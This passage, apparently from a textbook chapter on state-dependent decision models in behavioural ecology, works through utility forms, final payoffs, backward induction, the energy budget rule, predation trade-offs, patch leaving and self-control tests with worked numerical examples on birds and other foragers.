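Here a is the utility of full food and no safety, and b is the utility of full safety and no food. An agent's choices between lotteries can determine both numbers, just as they determined the utility of Bangkok. If the agent is indifferent between having only food for certain and a lottery with a 30% chance of both and a 70% chance of neither, then a is 0.3.

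Offering the agent a choice between two coin flips tests whether the interaction term is necessary. One flip gives it both food and safety or neither, and the other gives it only food or only safety. Food and safety each have a 50% chance in both flips, so the flips differ only in how the two are paired.

| Form of the function | Both or neither | Food only or safety only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum (a = b = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
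| Product (a = b = 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either factor nearly enough (a = b = 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The second flip is always worth (a + b)/2, so if an agent is indifferent between the flips, a + b = 1 and the factors don't interact. An agent that prefers the both-or-neither flip treats the factors as complements, each of little use without the other, while one that prefers the second flip treats them as substitutes.

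The interaction form has its own condition, which Keeney (1971) calls utility independence in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*. The agent's preferences between gambles on food must stay the same whatever its level of safety, and its preferences between gambles on safety must stay the same whatever its level of food. Stored fat and food from the next visit don't meet this condition, because a bird with 8 units of fat and one visit left prefers the steady bush, while a bird with 6 prefers the variable one. No choice of weights lets the interaction form represent both preferences, so the modeller should add the two quantities and assign utility to total reserves at dusk.

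Models of animals use sums or products, depending on the biology. Lucas and colleagues multiply the chance of not starving by the chance of escaping predators, because a bird needs both to stay alive. An equal-weight sum of food and safety would give half the maximum score to a well-fed bird caught by a hawk. McNamara and colleagues add the offspring an animal produces now to those it can expect later, because each counts whether or not the others exist.

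### One threshold, two thresholds or a curve

A step is the right final payoff when only one threshold matters, as for the bird at dusk. Destitution can create a similar step for people. *Dynamic Optimization and Adaptive Management* describes a model by Milner-Gulland, Mace and Scoones of farmers on very dry land, where maize usually does worse than millet. A household close to destitution should plant maize, because a bumper crop of maize might save it and even a good millet harvest would not. Richer households should plant millet, which varies less from year to year.

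Some animals have a second threshold. In Houston and Rosenström's example, surviving is worth 5 to the animal, and surviving and breeding at once is worth 7. Suppose it needs 10 units of food to survive and 14 to breed as well, and each of its options yields 12 units on average. A sure 12 units then scores 5, a moderate gamble with even odds of 10 or 14 scores 6, and a wild gamble with even odds of 8 or 16 scores 3.5.

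The moderate gamble wins because it gives the animal a chance to breed without risking its life. If surviving is worth S and breeding now adds R, the sure option scores S, the moderate gamble S + R/2, and the wild gamble S/2 + R/2. The moderate gamble is therefore best for any positive S and R, and their values only affect which option comes second. The wild gamble would beat the sure option if breeding now were worth more than surviving to breed later.

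The average return matters more. The next table keeps the same thresholds and the same spreads, 2 units either way for the moderate gamble and 4 for the wild one, and varies the average:

| Average return | Sure option | Moderate gamble | Wild gamble | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | Wild gamble |
| 8 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Either gamble |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Sure option |
| 12 | 5 | 6 | 3.5 | Moderate gamble |
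| 14 | 7 | 6 | 6 | Sure option |

The animal should gamble, then play safe, then gamble again, then play safe again as its prospects improve. Hurly used a two-threshold model to explain why rufous hummingbirds preferred an option of intermediate variability to both a less variable and a more variable one.

When every extra unit of reserves helps a little, a curved final payoff is better than a step. The textbook chapter includes code for a foraging model by Clark and Mangel in which an animal that ends with reserves of x, up to a maximum of 30, gets a final payoff of 60x/(x + 7.5). The first 5 units add 24 to the payoff, while the last 10 add only about 4.

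A curve is also better than a step when the model stops at an arbitrary point. If a model of one winter day ends at dusk with a step payoff, a bird with just enough fat to survive the night scores as well as a fat one, even though it will start the next day with almost no reserves. Houston and Rosenström explain that when more days remain, the value of reserves changes from a step to a curve that flattens as reserves increase. The final payoff for a day in midwinter should therefore be the value of waking up the next morning with whatever fat is left.

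The exact shape of the final payoff matters less the further away the end is. Suppose a fat bird has an 80% chance of being fat the next day, a 15% chance of being lean and a 5% chance of being dead. For a lean bird, the chances are 40% fat, 40% lean and 20% dead. One modeller gives a final payoff of 1 to every survivor, and another gives 1 to fat survivors and 0 to lean ones. With one day left, a lean bird is worth 84% as much as a fat one under the first payoff and 50% under the second. With five days left, the figures are 78% and 77%.

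McNamara and colleagues prove a general version of this for long winters in which conditions repeat from day to day. They suggest that for a small bird, about two weeks is usually long enough for the final payoff to stop affecting the behaviour the model predicts at the start. Lucas and colleagues ran their model for at least 65 days. A modeller who cares about behaviour in the last few days of winter, or whose model covers a single afternoon, still has to get the final payoff right.

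### How mistakes show themselves

When a model leaves out a state variable, the agent's choices can look inconsistent. An observer who records only fat and time may see two birds, both with 6 units of fat and one visit left, and find that one goes to the variable bush while the other digs up its buried seeds. If what the birds did that morning predicts which of them will dig, the difference is not just chance, and the state should include something from the morning.

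*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) develops a test of the Markov property for sequential decisions and treats the property as the basis for selecting state variables. If the property doesn't hold, the best policy may depend on earlier values that the state leaves out.

*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) offers a simpler check for artificial agents that learn by trial and error. One statistical model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. A second model predicts the first model's errors, once with the two previous steps and once without them. The score is the share of the error that adding those steps removes. When Mysore hid information from an agent balancing a pole on a cart, the score revealed the problem, and giving the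 agent a record of past observations restored its performance.

However, an incomplete state can still have a low score. Mysore added noise that carried over from one moment to the next and tested 16 combinations of task and learning method. As the carry-over got stronger, the score rose in 7 combinations and fell in 8. In simple tasks, the first model had already learned the pattern that the second was supposed to find.

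A wrong final payoff usually produces the wrong attitude to risk. Suppose a modeller gives the animal in the two-threshold example a final payoff with a single step at 10 units. With an average return of 12, both the sure option and the moderate gamble guarantee survival, so the animal should be indifferent between them. If the animal consistently takes the moderate gamble, the modeller should look for something it gains at 14.

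In 1993, Mace used this kind of reasoning to infer the goals of Gabbra herders in Ethiopia from whether they slowed the breeding of their sheep. A household that wants to take as much as possible from its herd should never slow breeding, one that wants to survive the short term should always slow it, and one that wants to survive the long term should slow it only if it is relatively wealthy. Mace's field data matched the last pattern. A survey of a few rich households could not have separated short-term from long-term survival, because rich households should slow breeding in both cases.

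It can be hard to tell a wrong final payoff from a missing state variable. A bird that needs 10 units of fat at dusk but has 4 units' worth of seeds in easy reach will act as if it needed only 6, and an observer who doesn't know about the seeds may conclude that the threshold is 6. Removing the seeds would show which explanation is right, because a bird whose threshold really was 6 would not change its behavior.

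Lucas and Zielinski did steal from Carolina chickadees in aviaries, though for another purpose, and the birds hid more food in response. Earlier models had led biologists to expect the birds to hide less food and put on more fat. In Lucas and colleagues' two-variable model, birds should hide a larger share of their food as theft rises from a low level, to make up for what they lose. Once theft is heavy enough, hiding food takes too much time away from resting in safety, and they should cut back.

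## How to find the best action in each state by working backwards

Once a modeller has chosen the state variables and the final payoff, they can calculate the best policy by backward induction. Because the value of an action now depends on what the agent will do later, the calculation starts with the last decision. No other decision follows it, so the modeller can find the best action in each state by comparing final payoffs. This gives every state a value just before the last decision, and the modeller uses those values to solve the decision before it, and so on back to the present. As *Dynamic Optimization and Adaptive Management* explains, each decision is then as easy to solve as the final one.

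### Bellman's equation

The mathematician Richard Bellman developed this method in the 1950s. Let Vₙ(x) be the value of state x with n decisions left, so that V₀(x) is the final payoff. Bellman's equation calculates each value from the values one step closer to the end:

Vₙ(x) = the largest, over all actions a, of [r(x, a) + the sum, over all next states y, of P(y | x, a) × Vₙ₋₁(y)]

Here r(x, a) is the immediate payoff, such as offspring produced now, and P(y | x, a) is the chance that action a leads from state x to state y. The value of a state is the immediate payoff from the best action plus the average value of the states that action may lead to. If only survival until dusk matters, r is always 0. Death is a state with a value of 0.

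A best policy must continue with a best policy from whatever state the first action leads to. Bellman called this the principle of optimality, and the equation relies on it. Suppose a bird's plan for the day included a poor plan for the afternoon if the morning was unlucky. Replacing the afternoon plan with a better one would raise the bird's chance of survival without changing the morning, so the original plan was not the best. This argument requires a state that passes the test in the previous section, because otherwise two birds in the same state might need different plans.

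### A bird that needs four units by dusk

Suppose a bird needs at least 4 units of food at dusk. Its final payoff is 1 if it has them and 0 otherwise. In each period, it can either take 1 unit for certain or gamble on a coin flip that yields 2 units or none.

The last decision is the same as in the earlier example, where the bird had time for one more visit. With one period left, a bird with 3 units should take the sure unit and has a value of 1. A bird with 2 units should gamble and has a value of 0.5. A bird with fewer than 2 units has a value of 0.

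With two periods left, the modeller needs only the values just found for one period left, which already account for what happens at dusk. A bird with 2 units that takes the sure unit will have 3 units and one period left, which is worth 1. If it gambles, it will have 4 or 2, which are worth 1 and 0.5, or 0.75 on average, so it should take the sure unit. A bird with nothing that takes the sure unit will have 1 unit and one period left, which is worth 0. If it gambles, it will have 2 or 0, which are worth 0.25 on average, so it should gamble.

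With three periods left, a bird with nothing can take the sure unit and reach a state worth 0.5, or gamble for an average of (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625. It should gamble. The full solution is:

| Reserves | At dusk | One period left | Two periods left | Three periods left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (either) | 0.25 (gamble) | 0.625 (gamble) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 (either) | 0.5 (either) | 1 (safe) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 (gamble) | 1 (safe) | 1 (either) |
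| 3 | 0 | 1 (safe) | 1 (either) | 1 (either) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bird chooses between two actions at each of 12 combinations of time and reserves below 4 units, so it has 2¹² = 4,096 possible policies. Backward induction finds the best one with 12 comparisons.

A bird that starts with nothing and has three periods left will end with 3 units and die if it always plays safe. If it always gambles, it needs to win at least two of three coin flips, which happens 50% of the time. Under the best policy, it survives 62.5% of the time. It gambles first, and if it wins, it takes the sure unit twice and is certain to survive. If it loses, it has to win both of the remaining flips.

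The values also show what one more unit of food is worth, which is the difference between neighbouring rows:

| The extra unit takes the bird from | At dusk | One period left | Two periods left | Three periods left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same unit of food can be worth anything from nothing to the difference between death and survival. The table also shows when the bird should gamble. Compared with the sure unit, the coin flip gives the bird an even chance of gaining a second unit and an even chance of losing the first. The bird should therefore gamble if the second unit is worth more than the first, using the values for the next period. For a bird with nothing and three periods left, the first unit will be worth 0.25 and the second 0.5, so it should gamble. For a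 bird with 2 units and two periods left, the first will be worth 0.5 and the second nothing, so it should take the sure unit.

Once working backwards has found the best policy, simulating it forwards shows what an observer would see. If many birds start with nothing and follow the best policy, all of them gamble in the first period, but only those that lost gamble again in the second. *Dynamic Optimization and Adaptive Management* describes how Milner-Gulland and colleagues simulated every path their farming households could take from a given starting wealth to find the chance of destitution.

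### Deriving the energy budget rule

A real bird may find hundreds of food items in a day, too many to work out by hand. But Stephens and Charnov (1982) showed in *Optimal foraging* that when an animal comes across food at random, the total energy it gains over a long period approaches a normal distribution (a bell curve).

Stephens had used this curve in 1981 to derive the energy budget rule. Let x be the bird's reserves now, c the reserves it needs at dusk, and T the hours left. It gains μ units an hour on average, and the standard deviation of one hour's gain is σ. At dusk its reserves will average x + μT, with a standard deviation of σ√T. If Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then

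chance of survival = Φ((x + μT − c) / (σ√T))

The top of the fraction is the bird's expected surplus at dusk, which is negative if it expects a shortfall. The bottom is the standard deviation of its total gain. Two options with the same average gain differ only in this standard deviation. A larger one moves the fraction towards 0 and the chance of survival towards 50%, which helps a bird that expects a shortfall and harms one that expects a surplus.

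If a bird expects to be 2 units short, increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 4 raises its chance of survival from 2% to 31%. If it expects a surplus of 2 units, the same increase cuts its chance from 98% to 69%.

The formula also covers options with different averages. Suppose a bird needs 10 units of food, has 7.5 and has five hours left. A steady option brings in 0.8 units an hour with a standard deviation of 1, and a variable option brings in 1 unit an hour with a standard deviation of 2. The steady option gives the bird a 75% chance of survival and the variable one 71%, so it should accept less food on average to get a steadier supply.

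McNamara and Houston (1992), in *Risk-Sensitive Foraging*, describe a model in which the same reasoning changes a bird's diet. To maximise its average intake, the bird should ignore the poorer of two types of prey and keep looking for the better one. But when survival seems likely, it should eat both, because that makes its intake steadier. When it is in danger of starving overnight, it should eat only the better prey, which makes its intake higher on average and more variable.

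Variation in waiting time can work the same way. Suppose a bird needs four items in ten minutes to survive. If one option always takes three minutes per item, the bird gets only three items and starves. If another option takes either one or five minutes per item, with equal chances, the bird gets four items in time as long as no more than one wait is long, which happens 31% of the time. With twelve minutes left, the fixed option always succeeds, while the variable option succeeds only 69% of the time. McNamara and Houston found a more complicated pattern when collecting an item can cost more energy than it provides. As reserves increase, the best choice can switch from the variable option to the steady one, back to the variable one, and then to the steady one again.

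### Choosing once and choosing as the day goes on

Stephens's derivation is static, meaning that the bird chooses one option and keeps to it until dusk. A sequential rule lets it choose again whenever its reserves change. McNamara solved the sequential problem in 1983 for a bird that can switch at any moment between two options with the same average gain. The best policy depends on a line:

x + μ × (hours left) = c

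Above the line the bird should take the steady option, and below it the variable one.

Both rules recommend the same first choice. The sequential rule does better because the bird can respond to its luck. McNamara and Houston report that a bird exactly on the line has a 50% chance of survival if it has to choose once. If it can switch, its chance is the larger standard deviation divided by the sum of the two. With standard deviations of 1 and 4, that is 4/5, or 80%. Below the line, the variable option's big swings soon carry the bird back up, and above it the steady option's small swings seldom carry it far down. The rest of the last column comes from solving the same model for birds off the line:

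| Expected surplus at dusk | Steady option all day | Variable option all day | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 31% | 49% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| +2 | 98% | 69% | 99% |

The sequential rule also predicts the order of the bird's choices. A bird that gambles and loses falls further below the line, so it should gamble again. Only a win can justify a switch to the steady option. Houston and Rosenström point out that many animals do the opposite, staying with a variable option after a win and leaving it after a loss. (A later section covers experimental tests of the rule.)

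### Why the step at dusk becomes an S-curve

Stephens's formula also explains why value rises smoothly with reserves before dusk. Suppose a bird needs 10 units and has a single food source that yields 1 unit an hour on average, after its own energy use, with a standard deviation of 1. Its chances of survival are:

| Reserves | At dusk | One hour left | Four hours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
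| 6 | 0% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 8 | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| 10 | 100% | 84% | 98% |
| 12 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The rise from near 0 to near 1 is more gradual when more time is left, because chance can change the bird's reserves more. Its midpoint also falls from 9 units of reserves with one hour left to 6 with four hours left, because the bird can expect to gain the rest.

The energy budget rule changes from gambling to playing safe exactly at the midpoint. The curve is convex below the midpoint, so by Jensen's inequality the bird should prefer variation there, and concave above it, where the bird should avoid variation. If the bird can switch between options, the curve is slightly different but is still convex and concave in the same places.

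Some researchers have overlooked this smoothing. In 2015, Lim, Wittek and Parkinson argued that the standard index of risk aversion, which measures how sharply a utility function bends, is not properly defined under the energy budget rule because the utility function is a step. Houston and Rosenström reply that the index should use the value function at the time of the decision, which is a smooth curve before dusk.

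### Low reserves without a reason to gamble

The rule assumes that the bird can starve only overnight. McNamara and Houston compare it with several models in which starvation works differently, and low reserves don't always favour gambling.

Take an animal that can feed around the clock and dies as soon as its reserves reach zero. Each hour it gains one unit with probability p or loses one with probability q, and otherwise stays level. If p is larger than q and there is no limit to what it can store, its chance of ever starving from reserves of x is

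(q/p)ˣ

Suppose the steady option has p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, and the variable option has p = 0.5 and q = 0.4. Both gain 0.1 units an hour on average. An animal with 3 units has a 30% chance of starving with the steady option and a 51% chance with the variable one. With 1 unit, the chances are 67% and 80%. The steady option is better at every level because there is no deadline and the animal only has to avoid reaching zero while its reserves grow.

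Interruptions to feeding can make gambling the best choice again, but not for animals with the lowest reserves. In Barnard and colleagues' model of common shrews, bad weather or a predator may stop the animal from feeding for a while. A shrew with very low reserves should play safe, since one bad outcome could kill it immediately. At slightly higher reserves it should gamble, because its main danger is an interruption that it can't yet outlast. With high reserves it should play safe again.

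A small bird in winter can starve during the day or overnight. In most models that include both dangers, the bird should gamble only near dusk, and only when its reserves are low but not about to run out. Early in the day it should play safe whatever its reserves.

McNamara and Houston measure how much a mistake matters by the future offspring an animal loses if it makes the mistake once and then behaves optimally. In the four-unit example, where survival stands in for offspring, a bird with nothing and three periods left loses 0.125 by taking the sure unit, and a bird with 3 units and one period left loses 0.5 by gambling. But evolution can correct a mistake only if animals are often in a position to make it, so McNamara and Houston multiply the loss by the chance of being in that state. In their winter model, few birds are ever in the wedge, so a bird that ignores it and always takes the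 steady option dies only slightly more often than one with the best policy. A bird that always takes the variable option dies much more often. Natural selection would therefore act much more strongly against needless gambling than against excessive caution.

### How much danger a meal is worth

So far the danger has been starvation, and the options have differed only in how much food they provide. Often the option with more food also exposes the animal to predators, a conflict that biologists call the starvation–predation trade-off.

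Foraging under predation risk can be modelled without any state. Ito's model in *Risk sensitivity of a forager with limited energy reserves in stochastic environments* assumes that an animal spends a fixed proportion of its life foraging, and multiplies its food gain by its chance of escaping predators. At one level of food supply, the best proportion is 27% when predators are fairly scarce and 9% when they are common. But this proportion is an average over a lifetime, so the model can't represent a strategy in which an animal forages today if it is lean and stays in if it is fat.

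The value function can, as it did for the vole in the previous section. Suppose an animal with reserves x can stay safe and gain nothing, or gain one unit of food and run a risk d of being killed. If V is the value at the next decision, the two are equally good when V(x) = (1 − d) × V(x + 1), which gives

d = 1 − V(x) / V(x + 1)

This is the break-even risk, the highest chance of death at which the food is still worth getting.

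Suppose the values for reserves of 0 to 4 are 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1:

| Reserves now | Value now | Value with one more unit | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |

An animal with no reserves will die if it stays in, so any chance of getting the food and surviving is worth taking. An animal with 3 units should stay in if the risk is above 10%.

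In practice an animal usually has several places to go, each with its own danger and its own chance of food. *Dynamic Optimization and Adaptive Management* includes code for Clark and Mangel's model of this choice, which uses the curved final payoff described in the previous section. There are three patches, and a visit to any of them uses one unit of energy. In the quiet patch, 1% of animals die and 20% find 2 units of food. In the rich patch, 5% die and half find 4 units. The third patch has no food and a 2% death rate, but an animal there can turn up to 4 units of its reserves above 4 into offspring. At the last decision, the three patches have these values:

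| Reserves | Quiet patch | Rich patch | Breeding patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.8 | 24.6 | 17.8 |
| 14 | 38.1 | 37.8 | 36.1 |
| 20 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 43.2 |

The leanest of these animals should accept the most danger, the middle one should feed in safety, and the fattest should breed. The death rate in the rich patch is 5% for all of them, but an animal with 20 units has much more to lose by dying and less use for the food.

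### Hungrier does not always mean bolder

An animal should sometimes accept less danger as it gets hungrier. The values above give the opposite pattern, but they were chosen to level off from the start. If reserves of 0 to 3 instead have values of 0.50, 0.52, 0.80 and 1, the break-even risks at reserves of 0, 1 and 2 are 4%, 35% and 20%. The hungriest animal should be the most cautious, because one unit of food barely improves its prospects.

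The break-even risk also depends on the size of the meal. If the same animal could get 2 units instead of 1, its value would rise from 0.50 to 0.80 and its break-even risk would be 37.5%. A hungry animal may therefore be right to refuse a risk of death for a small meal but accept the same risk for a larger one.

The break-even risk depends on how much food raises the animal's value in proportion to the value it already has, which it would lose by dying. The risk therefore rises with reserves only where the proportional gain also rises, as it does between reserves of 0 and 1 in the first example. An S-shaped value function is not enough to make the hungriest animal the most cautious. If the values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.35, the second unit adds more value than the first (0.15 against 0.10), but the break-even risk still falls from 50% to 43%.

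This distinction matters for an experiment on gray jays, North American birds that survive the winter on food they have hidden. Nevai, Waite and Passino (2007), in *State-dependent choice and ecological rationality*, offered each jay two tunnels. One had a single raisin 5 cm from the entrance, and the other had three raisins 45 cm in, where the bird would need longer to escape a predator. Before some trials, they gave the birds 250 extra raisins to hoard. If animals with more food should be more cautious, the extra raisins should have made the jays less willing to enter the tunnel with three raisins, but on average the jays became more willing.

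To explain this, Nevai and colleagues assumed that the value of a hoard follows an S-curve. A small hoard won't last the winter, so a few more raisins make little difference. Near the middle of the curve, each raisin helps a lot, and beyond that the benefit shrinks again. In their model, the advantage of the deep tunnel is

(extra food × slope of the value curve) − (extra risk of death × value now)

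The larger this advantage, the more often the jay picks the deep tunnel. But it makes errors, and it has a built-in bias towards safety. Using their settings for a jay that responds to about a day's worth of hoarding, with an extra risk of 0.16%, the model gives these results:

| Hoard as the jay perceives it | Value | Chance of choosing the deep tunnel | Break-even extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
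| 250 items | 0.002 | 16% | 3.6% |
| 500 items | 0.04 | 23% | 1.7% |
| 750 items | 0.22 | 39% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 items | 0.50 | 35% | 0.45% |
| 1,250 items | 0.73 | 18% | 0.19% |

An extra 250 items makes a jay with 500 bolder but a jay with 1,000 more cautious. The last column, however, falls from top to bottom. A jay that made no errors would choose the deep tunnel in every row, and would tolerate less danger with every item it stored. The S-curve alone therefore doesn't explain why the fed birds grew bolder. They must also choose imperfectly. When the hoard is nearly worthless, both tunnels lead to almost the same poor prospects, so the difference between them is too small to overcome the jay's bias towards safety.

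Nevai and colleagues acknowledge that their model describes imperfect choice. They defend the bias by arguing that a wild bird can't know how dangerous an unfamiliar tunnel is, so it may do well to overestimate the risk. The deep tunnel also takes longer, and the model doesn't account for animals' frequent preference for quick rewards.

The evidence is also weak. The extra raisins had a significant effect on the jays' average behavior but not on any individual jay, and only one bird ever preferred the deep tunnel. A gray jay stores tens of thousands of items a year, and at that level the model predicts no response to 250 more. To match the result, Nevai and colleagues had to assume that the jays behaved as if they had only about 1,000. They argue that discounting the hoard makes sense because other animals steal from it and food rots in warm autumn weather, but they chose that figure after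 seeing the results. They suggest that a proper test would need much larger changes, such as giving jays unlimited food for a long time.

### When other causes of death change the policy

Background mortality is biologists' term for a chance of death, such as from disease or accidents, that is the same whatever the animal does.

Disease doesn't change the best policy if the animal only has to stay alive. Suppose it kills 10% of birds in each period of the four-unit example. A bird with nothing and three periods left then survives with probability 0.625 × 0.9³ = 0.46 under the best policy and 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.36 if it always gambles. Every policy lasts three periods, so disease multiplies every chance of survival by 0.9³ and leaves their order unchanged. It also cancels out of the break-even risk, because V(x) and V(x + 1) shrink by the same factor.

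The cancellation fails if the animal can succeed sooner by one route than by another. Suppose an animal has 2 units, starves at 0, and breeds as soon as it reaches 6. A steady option adds 1 unit each period. A variable option adds 4 units or takes away 2, with equal chances, so it also averages 1. With no disease, the steady option is certain to succeed after four periods, while a single gamble has a 50% chance. With background mortality, the slow route has to survive four periods of it and the gamble only one:

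| Background deaths per period | Steady option until it breeds | One gamble now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 66% | 45% |
| 30% | 24% | 35% |

At 30%, the animal should gamble, even though the steady option never exposes it to starvation.

McNamara and Houston describe a fuller model by Merad in which an animal can breed repeatedly. It has a maximum level of reserves, and any food beyond that becomes offspring at once. They compare its best policy with that of an animal that is only trying to survive for as long as possible:

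| Aim | Gains energy on average, low reserves | Gains energy on average, high reserves | Loses energy on average, low reserves | Loses energy on average, high reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | Safe | Safe | Gamble | Safe |
| Breeding, no background deaths | Safe | Safe | Gamble | Gamble |
| Breeding, with background deaths | Safe | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |

In the bottom row, where food is plentiful, an animal should play safe when it is lean and gamble when it is fat, the reverse of the energy budget rule. Near its maximum reserves, a win gives it offspring immediately, and a loss only takes away food that it can probably replace. It could wait for those offspring if there were no background deaths, but otherwise it may die before producing them, so it should start gambling at lower reserves as the death rate rises.

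## How other available options change the best choice

What a meal is worth to an animal depends on its reserves and the dangers around it. It also depends on the other meals available, because the animal can't look for another meal while it is busy with this one. In economics, the opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative the agent gives up. For a foraging animal, what it gives up is mostly time.

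### When to refuse food

Suppose an animal searches for two kinds of food at once. The better kind contains 10 units of energy and takes 5 seconds to eat. The poorer kind contains 3 units and takes 3 seconds. The animal can't search while it eats, and it finds the better food an average of λ times per second of search.

If it eats only the better food, each second of search brings in 10λ units and leads to 5λ seconds of eating. Its average intake is therefore

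10λ / (1 + 5λ) units per second

The poorer food provides 3 units in 3 seconds, or 1 unit per second. The animal should stop for it only if that is more than it would otherwise earn in the same time:

1 > 10λ / (1 + 5λ), which simplifies to λ < 0.2

The animal should refuse the poorer food when it encounters the better food more than once every five seconds of search.

The abundance of the poorer food does not appear in this condition. If the animal finds it μ times per second of search and eats both kinds, its intake is (10λ + 3μ) / (1 + 5λ + 3μ), which gives these results:

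| Better food found per second of search | Intake from better food only | Intake from both, poorer food scarce (μ = 0.1) | Intake from both, poorer food common (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.17 |

In the bottom row, an animal that accepts the poorer food does worse when that food is common, because it stops for that food more often and each stop is a mistake.

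The same calculation works for any number of foods. Let g be the intake that the animal could achieve without a particular food. A meal with energy e that takes h seconds to eat then has a net gain of

e − g × h

and the animal should eat it if this is positive. When the better food turns up 0.4 times per second, g is 1.33, and the poorer food has a net gain of 3 − 4 = −1. At 0.1 times per second, g is 0.67 and the net gain is 3 − 2 = 1. The poorer food has the same energy and eating time in both places, so no fixed payoff for eating it can be right in both.

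This prey-choice rule assumes that the animal recognises each food immediately and aims only to maximise its average intake. It leaves out the animal's reserves, which can also change the best diet. For example, the bird in the previous section should eat both kinds of prey when it seems likely to survive.

### When to leave a patch

Much food comes in patches, such as a bush of berries or a stalk of flowers, and a patch yields less and less as an animal empties it. According to Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, published in 1976, an animal that is maximising its average rate of intake should leave a patch when its current rate of gain falls to the average rate for the whole environment, including the time spent travelling between patches.

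Let G(t) be the food gained in t minutes in a patch, and T the travel time to the next one. Average intake is G(t) / (T + t). At its highest point, one more moment in the patch brings in food at exactly the average rate, so

slope of G at t = G(t) / (T + t)

Suppose that G(t) = 12t / (t + 4). The patch then holds 12 units, and the animal would get half of them in the first 4 minutes. The best time to leave works out as twice the square root of T:

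| Travel time to the next patch (minutes) | Best stay (minutes) | Food taken | Rate of gain when leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.0 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 6 | 7.2 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 8 | 8.0 | 0.33 |

Every row describes the same bush. The animal should pick it over more thoroughly when the next one is further away.

The theorem ignores the animal's reserves, the time it has left, and predators, and each of these can change the best choice. Suppose a bird reaches a fresh bush 12 minutes before dusk, and the next bush is 4 minutes away. If it follows the theorem, it feeds for 4 minutes, travels for 4 and feeds for another 4, which brings in 12 units. If it stays, it gets only 9. But if hawks catch 5% of the birds that cross between bushes, a bird that needs 9 units or fewer should stay, because it will then certainly survive. A bird that needs 12 should still go, because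 otherwise it will starve. If only 8 minutes remained, even a hungry bird should stay, because leaving after 4 minutes would get it to the second bush just as it got dark.

The best choice also depends on where the predators are. If the hawks watch the bushes and leave travelling birds alone, a bird that needs 4 units should feed for 2 minutes and then hide. An animal loses less by leaving if it can do something useful on the way, as a male can by looking for mates. So a biologist who sees an animal stay longer than the theorem predicts can't conclude that it has misjudged the patch.

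### Waiting for a larger reward

In a standard test of self-control, an animal chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Researchers often call an animal impulsive if it takes the small reward. Suter, Radford and Houston (2026) apply the logic of opportunity cost to these tests, which changes what researchers can infer from the choice.

Suppose an animal can have 2 units of food after 4 seconds or 5 units after 10 seconds. Waiting for the larger reward adds 3 units and takes 6 more seconds, so the animal should take the smaller one if it could earn more than half a unit per second elsewhere in that time. An animal that takes the smaller reward may therefore have good alternatives, or have learned to expect them, and may not find waiting difficult. Two animals with equal self-control could then score differently because one comes from a place with more food.

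The best choice also depends on the time between trials. If the next choice came immediately after each reward, both options would provide half a unit per second. But experimenters usually impose a gap. With a gap of 60 seconds, the larger reward provides 4.3 units a minute and the smaller one 1.9, because the extra 6 seconds are now a small part of each cycle. Schuck-Paim and colleagues point out that a longer gap can make an animal look less impulsive when all that has changed is which option provides more food. They add that a longer gap leaves the animal hungrier, and that published experiments conflict on whether hunger makes animals more or less willing to wait.

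### A fallback food that the animal leaves alone

In all these cases, the alternatives affect a choice because the animal will use them later. An option can also matter even if the animal will probably never use it.

Suppose an animal has no food in reserve, and its prospects tomorrow are worth 1.0 if it has two units of food, 0.7 if it has one and 0.2 if it has none. Today it can take one unit for certain or a gamble with equal chances of two units and none. The certain unit is worth 0.7 and the gamble is worth (1.0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, so the animal should take the certain unit.

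Now add some tough roots, which will still be there tomorrow. They raise the value of having no reserves from 0.2 to 0.5, because an animal that loses the coin flip can dig them up. They make no difference to an animal that has food. The coin flip is now worth (1.0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and the animal should gamble. Eating the roots today is worth only 0.6, so they are the worst option on today's menu:

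| Choice today | Value without the roots | Value with the roots available |
|---|---|---|
| Sure unit | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Coin flip | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Eat the roots | – | 0.6 |

The animal's state is the same in both columns. An observer would see it switch from the sure unit to the coin flip when a worse option appeared, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. The switch also violates regularity, since the coin flip's share of choices rises from 0% to 100%.

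The coin flip becomes the better choice only if the roots are reasonably dependable. It beats the sure unit only if having no reserves is worth more than 0.4. If the roots will still be there with probability q, having no reserves is worth 0.2 + 0.3q, so q must be above two thirds. The roots must also help an animal with no reserves more than they help one with a single unit. If they raised the value of one unit from 0.7 to 0.8, the sure unit would again be better.

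With one change to the numbers, the choices run in a circle. Suppose the roots are a little more nourishing, so that eating them today is worth 0.72, and everything else stays the same. If we offer the animal two options at a time, it should choose:

- the sure unit over the coin flip (0.7 against 0.6, with no roots to fall back on)
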